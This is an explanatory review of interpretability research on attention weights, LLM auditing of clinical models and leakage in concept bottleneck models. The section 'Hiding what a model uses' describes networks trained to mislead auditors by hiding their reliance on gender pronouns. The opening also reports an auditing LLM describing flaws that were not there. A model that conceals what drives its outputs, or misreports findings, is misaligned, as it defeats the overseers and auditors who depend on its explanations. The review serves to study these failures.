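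*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports a more demanding test with a much newer language model, GPT-6 Astra. Liu and Yang trained models on data from about 11,700 patients in a stroke trial. They made 32 versions, including explainable boosting machines and neural networks, and planted a flaw, such as a reversed risk factor, in 24 of them. GPT-6 Astra could only choose inputs and see the predictions, without access to graphs or weights, yet it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A program written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

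GPT-6 Astra also wrote formulas to imitate the models. These accounted for 99% of the variation in the boosting machines' outputs and 94% for the neural networks, so the additive models were easier to describe even without access to their structure. But the formulas had a median of 128 terms, too many for most people to check. GPT-6 Astra also reported 1,089 problems that a program could check, and 60% of them failed a test that the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failures were real but small irregularities, while 15% of all 1,089 reports described something that wasn't in the model.

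Liu and Yang also tested which unexpected relationships in the models held for later patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 from the versions without planted flaws, and 11% of them held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. After Liu and Yang discarded those that failed a check on the original training data, 33% of the remaining relationships held, about the same as the 30% for a conventional statistical search.

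## Do attention weights explain what a transformer does?

Attention weights give each word in a text a percentage, which resembles the contribution a reader can look up for each input in an additive model. These percentages match the words' influence on the output fairly well in very simple networks, but much less well once a network has mixed the words together, as transformers do in every layer. Researchers can now get useful information from attention in models with billions of parameters, but they need either a second method to interpret the attention weights or extra training to simplify them.

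### From alignment to explanation

The network calculates each token's attention weight, αᵢ, from a score, sᵢ, and uses the weights to average what the tokens supply:

αᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

output = α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the token's *value*, a list of numbers computed from its hidden state. The *softmax* function converts scores into weights. For example, it turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It never produces a weight of exactly zero. In a transformer, the score measures how well a *query* from the token receiving information matches a *key* from the token supplying it. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which do this calculation in parallel with different queries, keys and values.

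Attention was originally a way to align words in machine translation. If a system outputs "Hund" and gives most of its attention weight to "dog", the weights look like a record of which word it was translating. But even a translation system can give most of its attention to other words. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained an English–German system and used a separate program to match the words in each pair of sentences. On average, the system gave the matching English words 20.6% of its attention, compared with 5.9% if it had weighted all words equally. On artificial tasks such as copying a sequence, the correct token received 94–99% of the attention.

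### The dispute over explanation

The best-known dispute about attention concerned networks simpler than transformers. Most were BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions and produce a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these states, and the result determines the answer. Each state can contain information from the whole text, so a high weight on the state for "waste" doesn't necessarily mean the word "waste" affected the answer.

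*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) tested such networks on film reviews, news articles, hospital notes and questions about texts. Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with their ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's input. They measured agreement with a correlation that is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. The average correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the averages rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

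They then kept the trained network fixed and changed its attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste". Moving the emphasis to "was" gave practically the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In every dataset, they found many texts for which very different weights gave nearly the same prediction. The main exception was hospital notes about patients with diabetes, in which a few words probably determined the answer.

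In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less strict test, asking only whether the weights identify the most important hidden states, whatever words those states represent. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the network changed its answer. In networks that weighted the sentences of a document, the answer stayed the same for at least 84% of the documents in each of four datasets, perhaps because several sentences supported the same answer.

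They therefore removed more and more states until the answer changed. An accurate ranking should change it after few removals. Removing states in order of attention usually took fewer removals than removing them at random, but ranking them by gradient worked better still. In every network that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In networks without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

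Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace changed the weights. A network learns its attention together with its other parts, so weights chosen separately for each text may be ones that no trained network would produce. Film reviews in the data have 179 tokens on average, and many different weighted averages of 179 states give the same yes/no answer.

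Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests than Jain and Wallace had used. To check whether a network needs attention at all, they gave every word the same weight. This hardly reduced performance on two sets of news articles, so they dropped those datasets. They also trained whole new networks to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. They found such networks, but the weights differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found.

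Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the weights from each network to guide a simpler model that processes one word at a time. The table gives the simpler model's F1 score, which measures how well it finds positive cases while avoiding false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| The simple model's own attention | 0.699 | 0.888 |
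| Original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

On film reviews, the network trained to attend differently scored 0.905, about the same as the original, but its weights were worse guides than equal weights. So the original attention had picked out words useful for judging reviews.

The two sides also meant different things by "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful account of why the network gave an answer, and argued that two very different sets of weights can't both be the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter regarded attention as *an* explanation, not the only one, and thought a plausible account could be enough for some purposes. They accepted that their results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. Their guiding test shows that the weights contain information about the task, but can't show that the network's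 answer for a particular review depended on the highlighted words.

The evidence from correlations is weaker than it looks, because explanation methods tend to disagree with one another, according to *Order in the Court* (2021). Still, Jain and Wallace found that gradients generally agreed better than attention did with the effects of deleting words. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) helps explain the disagreement. In its BiLSTMs, attention correlated at about 0.5 to 0.8 with the importance of the hidden states, but only 0.2 to 0.4 with the importance of the original words.

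### Hiding what a model uses

Pruthi and colleagues showed that someone could exploit this gap to mislead an auditor. They trained networks to identify from short biographies which physicians were surgeons, in data where gender was a strong clue. A BiLSTM was right 96.4% of the time and gave half its attention to words such as "he" and "Ms.". When training discouraged attention to these words, the model gave them less than 0.1% and was just as accurate. Without the words, accuracy was 93.3%.

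A second task gave clearer evidence that the network still used the hidden words. The task was to identify a person's gender from a biography, using labels that the researchers had assigned from the pronouns alone. A BiLSTM was right 63% of the time without the pronouns and every time with them, even though it put almost no attention on them. The method also worked on BERT, a transformer with 12 layers.

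Three graduate students then looked at biographies with the attention weights highlighted. They suspected that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary network's predictions and none of the manipulated network's. They rated the manipulated network's highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary network's, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00.

The networks kept using the pronouns in at least two ways. In the BiLSTM, the hidden states of neighbouring words also contained information about the pronouns, so the model was still right more than 99% of the time after the researchers set the attention on the pronouns to zero. A simpler network, which couldn't mix words before the attention layer, gave the pronouns larger vectors, which made up for their small weights. Both effects can also occur in models that weren't trained to deceive.

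### What happens in deeper models

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of the networks in the dispute had only one attention mechanism. A transformer has many, and its later layers work on hidden states that earlier layers have already mixed.

Suppose a transformer has two layers with one head each. In the second layer, the output position gives a weight of 0.9 to position A and 0.1 to position B. But in the first layer, A took 0.8 of its content from B and kept only 0.2 of its own, while B attended only to itself. Ignoring everything except the weights, the output's content comes from:

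A: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

B: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82

Someone looking at the last layer would conclude that A supplied 90% of the content, when 82% of it came from B.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced *attention rollout*, which does this multiplication through all the layers. It also accounts for skip connections, which carry each position's earlier hidden state forward. According to *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), rollout assumes that half of each new state comes from the old one. In the example, A's state after the first layer is then 60% A and 40% B. The output position keeps half its own state and takes 45% from A's state and 5% from B's, so A contributes 0.45 × 0.6 = 27% and B contributes 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 23%.

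A is now slightly ahead again, so the answer depends heavily on the assumption about skip connections. In a real model, the proportions may not be half and half. Even so, rollout matched gradients and the effects of blanking out words better than raw attention did.

Rollout still doesn't account for the size of the value vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 makes a contribution of length 0.08. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 makes a contribution of length 0.4, which is five times as large.

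Different attention weights can produce exactly the same output from a head. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The output is 1 if the middle token gets all the weight, and also if the other two get half each. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) explains that infinitely many sets of weights can lead to the same prediction when a text has more tokens than a head has dimensions, so the problem is worse for longer texts.

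Different sets of attention weights can produce the same output, so part of the pattern on a heat map may have no effect on it. This doesn't make the model's weights wrong, because they are the ones it computes. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) mathematically removes the part that has no effect. In BERT, this eliminates most of the attention to the token that marks the end of a text segment.

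### Attention sinks

Large language models also give a lot of attention to *attention sinks*, which are tokens with little content, especially the first token of the text. A common explanation, described in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), is that the softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one, so the weight still has to go somewhere when no token is a good match. It tends to go to the first token because every later token can attend to that one.

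A modest difference in scores is enough to create a sink. If the first of 1,000 tokens scores 7 points higher than all the others, which are tied, it receives

e⁷ / (e⁷ + 999) = 52%

of the weight. A reader might think that the model considers this token very important, when its value may add almost nothing to the output. The size of the effect varies between heads. *Surgery* (2026) reports that in Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model with about eight billion weights, one head in the last layer gives the sink a lot of attention and one in the first layer gives it little.

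Sinks nevertheless matter to how a model works. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that when researchers tried to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens, the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out. Keeping just four of those first tokens fixed the problem. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) suggests that sinks may also be useful because they slow the mixing of tokens.

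The same heat map can therefore have different explanations. A head may be using the sink to do nothing, or the model may be storing information there for later use. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that researchers had lacked a practical way to tell visually similar sinks apart.

Several architectural changes reduce attention sinks. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 proposal to add a constant to the softmax's denominator. If the constant is 1 and three tokens all score −5, each gets a weight of 0.007 instead of ⅓, so the head can give almost no attention to any of them. Another approach adds a gate after each head that can shut off the head's output. In a newer design, three of every four layers keep a running summary of the text, and the fourth uses ordinary attention.

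These changes remove one source of misleading weights, but they don't necessarily make attention easier to read. With a gate, a head could give 90% of its weight to a token and still pass on nothing, so a reader has to check the gate as well. The layers that keep a running summary don't produce an ordinary map of weights over earlier tokens.

### Which passages does an answer depend on?

Some attention heads are much more informative than others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a question about a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game. When the model answers "21 yards", one head attends to the three distances of his field goals, while others attend to apparently unrelated words. Averaging the weights across all heads can hide the useful one.

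Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head. It gives every passage a score:

score = sum over all heads of (coefficient × attention to the passage)

To learn the coefficients, AT2 removes random parts of 2,000 texts, 32 times each, and measures how the probability of the model's original answer changes. This takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times. But the coefficients then work for new texts, and scoring a new text takes less than half as long as running the model once.

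The researchers tested AT2 on versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps. AT2 predicted the effect of removing passages about as well as methods that run a new set of removals for every text. It consistently beat gradients and average attention, which did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. When the researchers used AT2 to delete less important passages, the models answered questions more accurately.

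So attention in models of this size contains reliable information about which passages an answer depends on, but extracting it from the raw weights requires first testing the model by removing text. AT2 is in effect a post-hoc explanation that uses attention as its input, and it doesn't show what the model did with a passage.

### Training attention to be sparse

Another approach is to change the model so that it has fewer connections to read. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a switch to every connection between two tokens in every head. Further training turns off as many connections as possible while keeping the model's loss close to its original level. Unlike a connection with a small softmax weight, a switched-off connection carries no information, although the same information can still travel by another route.

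| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Although the percentages are similar, the numbers of connections differ greatly. If each token can attend to itself and all earlier tokens, a text of 64 tokens has 2,080 possible connections per head and one of 512 tokens has 131,328. The average head would keep about five connections in GPT-2 and about 580 in OLMo. A person could inspect five, but 580 in each of many heads is too many to read without first selecting the ones that matter for a task.

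A particular task can depend mostly on a few heads. Draye and colleagues looked for the fewest heads that account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. To copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed nine, most of which visibly attended a fixed distance back. Across other tasks and both models, sparse training reduced the number of heads by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5 and connections by 5.4 to 97.

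The researchers studied individual features only in GPT-2, because the necessary tools were too expensive to train for OLMo. When the model completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small", five attention heads carry most of the relevant information in the sparse version, compared with more than 40 in the original.

The researchers warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. The MLPs between the attention layers are as hard to interpret as before. The sparse model also differs slightly from the original, so a simple circuit in the sparse model doesn't prove that the original works the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that the method requires fine-tuning an already trained model.

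### Why a head attends where it does

Even a clear attention map doesn't show why a head attends to a particular token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model of undisclosed size. The researchers first trained separate networks, called *sparse autoencoders*, to express each hidden state as a sum of features that people can try to name.

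An attention score comes from multiplying a query by a key, so it splits into one term for each pair of features. If the query is q₁ + q₂ and the key is k₁ + k₂, then

score = q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂

The largest terms show which features made the head attend to the token. Actual scores also include terms for whatever the autoencoders don't capture.

In one test, researchers asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They found one group of heads that attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits and another that attends to it when the colour doesn't. They had expected Haiku instead to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the question. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to both groups' queries, Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is much stronger evidence than a heat map, because the researchers changed the supposed cause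 and the answer changed with it. The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

In another case, Haiku completed a sentence about Aunt Sally with her name. To disrupt this completion, the researchers had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, later heads compensate. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

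The method explains attention scores better than it explains attention weights, because a token's weight also depends on the scores of competing tokens. Researchers still have to find the important competitors by hand. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers found that certain heads attend to a "correct answer" feature on the option "1945". They couldn't fully trace how Haiku identified the correct answer, because part of the path ran through information that the autoencoders missed.

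Other researchers have approached the same problem without using autoencoders for every hidden state. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for simple features that the model writes into tokens and that cause a head to attend to those tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits attention scores into contributions from features, and measures how much of each score those features leave unexplained.

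## Do concept bottlenecks use only the concepts they name?

A concept bottleneck names the properties behind an answer, whereas attention weights can only show which part of the input affected it. The network first scores a list of concepts, such as black wings or bone spurs, and then predicts its answer from those scores. But the scores often contain more information than the concept names suggest. Networks have predicted labels well from irrelevant concepts, and even from random words. Researchers can limit this extra information, but the model usually becomes less accurate or needs more computing time or labelling.

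### Two stages, trained in three ways

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide a neural network into two functions:

concepts = g(input)

label = f(concepts)

The concept predictor, g, might turn a knee X-ray into scores for bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The label predictor, f, turns those scores into a grade of arthritis. To build such a model, an engineer resizes one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one neuron per concept, and trains each neuron to match labels that people have supplied. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

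- *Independent* training fits f to the true concept values, although f will later receive g's predictions.
- *Sequential* training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions.
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimizing label loss + λ × concept loss, where a larger λ gives the concepts more weight.

The experiments used 36,369 knee X-rays, labeled with ten concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labeled with 112 yes/no attributes.

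| Model | X-rays: root mean square error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottlenecks matched the ordinary network on X-rays, and the joint version came close on birds. The bottlenecks also got about 97% of the individual bird attributes right, compared with about 91% when the researchers tried to read the same attributes from the layers of an ordinary network after training.

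Concepts also made the network less dependent on the backgrounds of photographs. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the concept predictor was trained on examples of it against many backgrounds.

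### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change its score, and f will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

The effect of correcting concepts depended heavily on the training method. With all ten X-ray concepts corrected, the independent bottleneck was the most accurate, because its label predictor had learned from true values. In a joint model trained with little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01), corrections slightly increased the error. On birds, corrections improved every version except the standard joint model, which was the most accurate without corrections. If the true concept values make a model's answers worse, its label predictor must have been using the concept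 scores for something other than the concepts they name.

The bird results also overstate the benefit of human help. Koh and colleagues assumed that experts never misidentify an attribute. They gave every bird of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote, so correcting all of them nearly identifies the species.

### How a "yes" can carry the label

Suppose a network must tell cats from dogs using a single concept, "has fur". Both animals have fur, so the concept is useless for the task. But if the concept predictor g gives every cat a score of 0.99 and every dog 0.51, the classifier f can call everything above 0.75 a cat. Both scores round to "has fur", so the concept predictor looks perfect after rounding. Information that travels through a concept's score but isn't part of its stated meaning is called *leakage*.

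Joint training can reward leakage. For a concept that is present, the usual loss is −ln(score), which is 0.01 for a score of 0.99 and 0.67 for 0.51. If half the animals are dogs, scoring them 0.51 instead of 0.99 raises the average concept loss by 0.33. A network that guesses between cat and dog has a label loss of ln 2 = 0.69, and the leaked information reduces this almost to zero. If the concept loss has a weight of λ = 1, the leaking network has the lower total loss. Scores of 0.99 for cats and 0.97 for dogs also encode the difference, but raise the concept loss by only 0.01. Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the bird model, which reduces the penalty for leakage further.

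Suppose a supervisor sees that the network has given a dog a score of 0.51 for having fur, takes this as uncertainty, and corrects the score to 1. Although the dog does have fur, the correction changes the network's answer to "cat".

### Tests with missing and meaningless concepts

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested for leakage by training X-ray models with only one concept at a time. A network that used only the concept should do no better than a model given the concept's true value. Models given the true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint bottleneck's error was between 0.44 and 0.50, hardly worse than its 0.42 with all ten concepts. Independent and sequential bottlenecks stayed much closer to the true-value models, which suggested that training the concept predictor separately would prevent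 leakage.

Concept bottlenecks can use information beyond the concepts they name. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a sequential bottleneck to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no, and a model using only those answers would be right 50% of the time. The bottleneck was right 69% of the time. The probability it assigns to "is a four", for example, depends on how far an image lies from the border between "four" and "not four", so it still reflects differences among the other digits.

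They then made meaningless concepts by drawing random planes through the space of pixel values and recording which side each image fell on. The task was again to tell odd from even. "Soft" concepts pass the predicted probability to f, while "hard" concepts pass only yes or no.

| Random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 2 | 65% | 72% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

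A similar network using the raw pixels was right 99% of the time. Rounding the scores to yes or no helps, but 100 meaningless yes/no answers still carry a good deal of information about a simple image. A longer list of concepts therefore gives a network more ways to use information the concepts don't name, even though the list seems to explain more.

Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. In another experiment, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive. The signs of two of the numbers determine the label when they agree, which happens half the time. Otherwise the label depends on the third sign, and a guess is right half the time, so the best possible accuracy from two signs is 75%. A joint bottleneck with concepts for only those two signs exceeded 90%. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled neuron to absorb the missing concept,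 but it didn't do so reliably.

A concept predictor can also be accurate without detecting the feature it is named after. Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to find the pixels that affected the prediction of each bird concept. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the map for leg colour missed the legs, even in independently trained models. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that such maps may be unsuited to concept bottlenecks. But the result is plausible, because all birds of a species have the same labels in these data, so a network that recognizes a species by its head can predict its leg colour without detecting the legs.

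### Measuring leakage

Accuracy alone can't reveal leakage, so several groups have tried to measure it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well the learned and the true concepts predict the label, starting with the concepts least related to the label. Any advantage for the learned concepts counts as leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues estimate how much unintended information the concept representations contain in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to make the estimate.

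*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two published measures to four kinds of bottleneck. The first is how much more information a concept's score carries about the label than the concept's true value does. In the fur example, the true value carries no information about whether an animal is a cat or a dog, while the score carries one bit. The second measure makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts.

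| Bottleneck | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These figures come from a single training run. The energy-based model gets an almost perfect leakage score only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore evidence of transparency only if the label depends on the concepts.

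### Wider concepts

*Concept embedding models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score. The numbers vary with the image, so two birds with black wings can have different "black wings" lists. The lists can make up for missing concepts because they carry more information about the image. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that this extra information may also make the models less interpretable than standard bottlenecks. Their leakage scores above, nearly twice those of standard bottlenecks, fit that criticism.

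Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are almost never complete. He considers leakage benign if it supplies information the list lacks and if each concept's own information stays in a part of the representation that changes when that concept is corrected. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that penalizes wrong labels after the true concept values replace the predicted ones.

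The main example is a bird classifier with only 22 attributes and 500 additional unnamed neurons. Trained with the new term, it identified 73% of birds correctly, compared with 48% for an independent bottleneck with the same attributes, and predicted the attributes about as well. Corrections improved its answers only when it was trained with the new term. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched those of the independent bottleneck, compared with 4.5 between two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points.

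This is good evidence that a leaky model can respond sensibly to corrections, but weaker evidence that a reader can understand the model's answers, because the five largest weights leave out the combined effect of the 500 unnamed neurons. Those neurons presumably account for most of the 25-point gain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts only partially explain the predictions, but argues that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from a poor model. A birdwatcher may well agree, but a doctor who needs to know whether anything besides the listed symptoms affected a diagnosis has reason to disagree.

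### Reaching ImageNet

Labelling 112 attributes for 200 bird species is feasible, but few organizations could label thousands of concepts in ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs. Later methods use other models in place of this manual labelling. *Post-hoc concept bottlenecks*, introduced in 2023, start from a trained network and use example images or a text description to find a direction in its hidden state for each concept. These directions define an added layer that, unlike a post-hoc explanation, takes part in the prediction. Label-free bottlenecks also get the list of concepts from a language model, and a model that matches images with text helps connect each concept to the network.

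*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) used GPT-3 to produce 4,523 concepts for ImageNet and reached an average accuracy of 71.95%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same type. Judged by accuracy alone, then, concept bottlenecks can handle large image datasets with a modest loss.

When the researchers asked GPT-3 for concepts a second time, they got 4,380, and the model built from them was 71.89% accurate. Yet the two models' explanations of the same photograph could use noticeably different concepts and weights. As with small decision trees that predict equally well, a concept's presence in one model's explanation is poor evidence that the task requires it.

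### Random words

A harder test is to replace the concepts with random words. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies in which enough random words gave about the same accuracy as concepts from people or language models.

Simple algebra explains this. Suppose a network's last layer has two features, a and b, and the bottleneck computes two "concepts" from them:

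pizza = a + b

violin = a − b

The label predictor can recover a as (pizza + violin)/2 and b as (pizza − violin)/2, so the two scores preserve all the information in a and b, whatever the concepts are called. In general, a label predictor can recover all the features if it has as many different weighted sums of them as there are features. The network under the ImageNet bottleneck has 2,048 features and the bottleneck has 4,523 concepts, so a label predictor that used all the concept scores could in principle recover every feature the original network had computed.

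One defence is to limit the label predictor to a few concepts at a time. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues proposed measuring this by the average number of non-zero weights per class. De Santis and colleagues instead count the concepts needed to make up 95% of the total contribution to a class's score, so that a varied class such as "pineapple" can draw on different concepts in different photographs. They compared models in which this number averaged five.

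| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues' bottleneck | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |

On ImageNet, the label-free method scored about ten points below its published accuracy. Much of the published accuracy had depended on many small contributions that nobody would read.

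De Santis and colleagues do better by taking concepts from the original network instead of guessing them in advance. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features in the network and GPT-4.1 to name each feature from photographs that strongly activate it. GPT-4.1 then labels up to 1,000 photographs for each concept, and the researchers train a new concept layer on these labels. They don't use the autoencoder's features directly, because a name is only a hypothesis about what a feature detects.

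Leakage can occur even when a model uses only a few concepts per prediction. VLG-CBM, a 2024 method, assigned concepts to each bird species and searched for them only in photographs of that species. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the real concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza", the method came close to the original network's accuracy using only one or two phrases per prediction. If "bird pizza" can be marked as present only in photographs of crows, it acts as a label for crows. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers searched for every phrase in every photograph.

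Their own method also passed only part of the test. Real concepts were clearly more accurate than random words when each prediction used three to five, but the two were about equally accurate at ten or more. Even short lists of random words did much better than guessing, so limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage without eliminating it.

### Are the supplied concepts correct?

Language models sometimes propose concepts that no photograph could show. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" and "medical report" among the proposed concepts. A network trained to detect these concepts must be responding to something else in the image.

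Labels from a model can be wrong too. The researchers compared GPT-4.1's labels with human ones for 293 bird attributes, where random guessing would agree 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with people 66% of the time when it had only the attribute's name, and 69% when it also had 25 example photographs. Agreement rose to 74% when it labelled one photograph at a time instead of a grid of 25. Some of the disagreements are surely human errors, because a single non-expert labelled each attribute and few people can reliably tell a red belly from a rufous one.

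On ImageNet, the new concept layer predicted GPT-4.1's labels with an AUC of 0.89. That shows the concepts are learnable and consistent, but not that they match their names. The explanations can still help find mistakes. One model wrongly diagnosed a skin cancer because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that weren't there, and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

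### What the remedies cost

Hard concepts are the most direct remedy for leakage. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez compared them with soft concepts on the bird data. They counted a photograph's concepts as correct only if all 112 were right, a much stricter measure than the average accuracy across concepts, which Koh and colleagues reported as 97%.

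| Bottleneck | All concepts right | Species right | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% | 0.9 hours |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 2.1 hours |
| Hard, one concept at a time | 81.4% | 81.7% | 4.6 hours |

The joint model identified most species but almost never got every concept right, and correcting its concepts made its predictions worse. Plain hard concepts reduce accuracy by less than three percentage points. The version in the last row recovers most of that loss by using the earlier concepts to predict each new one, so it can learn that an animal with fur won't have scales. It takes about five times as long to train as the soft model.

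*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) estimates the concept predictor's uncertainty by running it several times with random parts switched off. On artificial data with uninformative concepts, averaging the probabilities from these runs appeared to let information leak again. Keeping the concepts hard, by first rounding each run's probabilities to yes or no, brought accuracy back to about 50%, which is chance level.

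If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model that uses only hard concepts will be inaccurate. Havasi and colleagues add a *side channel* of unnamed yes/no concepts that the network learns itself. Koh and colleagues had worried that such a channel would duplicate the named concepts and make corrections ineffective, but corrections still worked well in Havasi and colleagues' experiments. The model can also predict without the side channel, so a user can see how much accuracy depends on it. But the unnamed concepts remain unexplained, and training on hospital records took about 19 times as long as training a soft bottleneck.

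Concept whitening is meant to reduce leakage by forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of three concepts from any part of the representation, because uncorrelated quantities can be closely related, as a number and its absolute value can be. A stronger penalty could remove more of the shared information, but no penalty can supply a missing concept, so a model that uses only 22 bird attributes will misidentify many birds.

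A better list avoids that loss but needs more labels. Naming and labelling 2,648 ImageNet concepts cost about $420 at the prices De Santis and colleagues paid. The cost was this low because GPT-4.1 labelled only a small sample of photographs for each concept. They estimate that using an object detector to search every photograph for every concept, as the corrected version of VLG-CBM requires, would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

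## Can named concepts be built into a large language model?

A language model needs a much longer list of concepts than a bottleneck for photographs, because it must handle any subject and selects each token from roughly 100,000, while the bottleneck selects from at most a thousand or so classes. In 2026 Guide Labs, a San Francisco start-up, released Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights and a layer of 33,732 named concepts just before its output. The named concepts contribute to its predictions, but unnamed ones appear to contribute more. Guide Labs argues that such models become easier to interpret as they grow, but its evidence is mixed.

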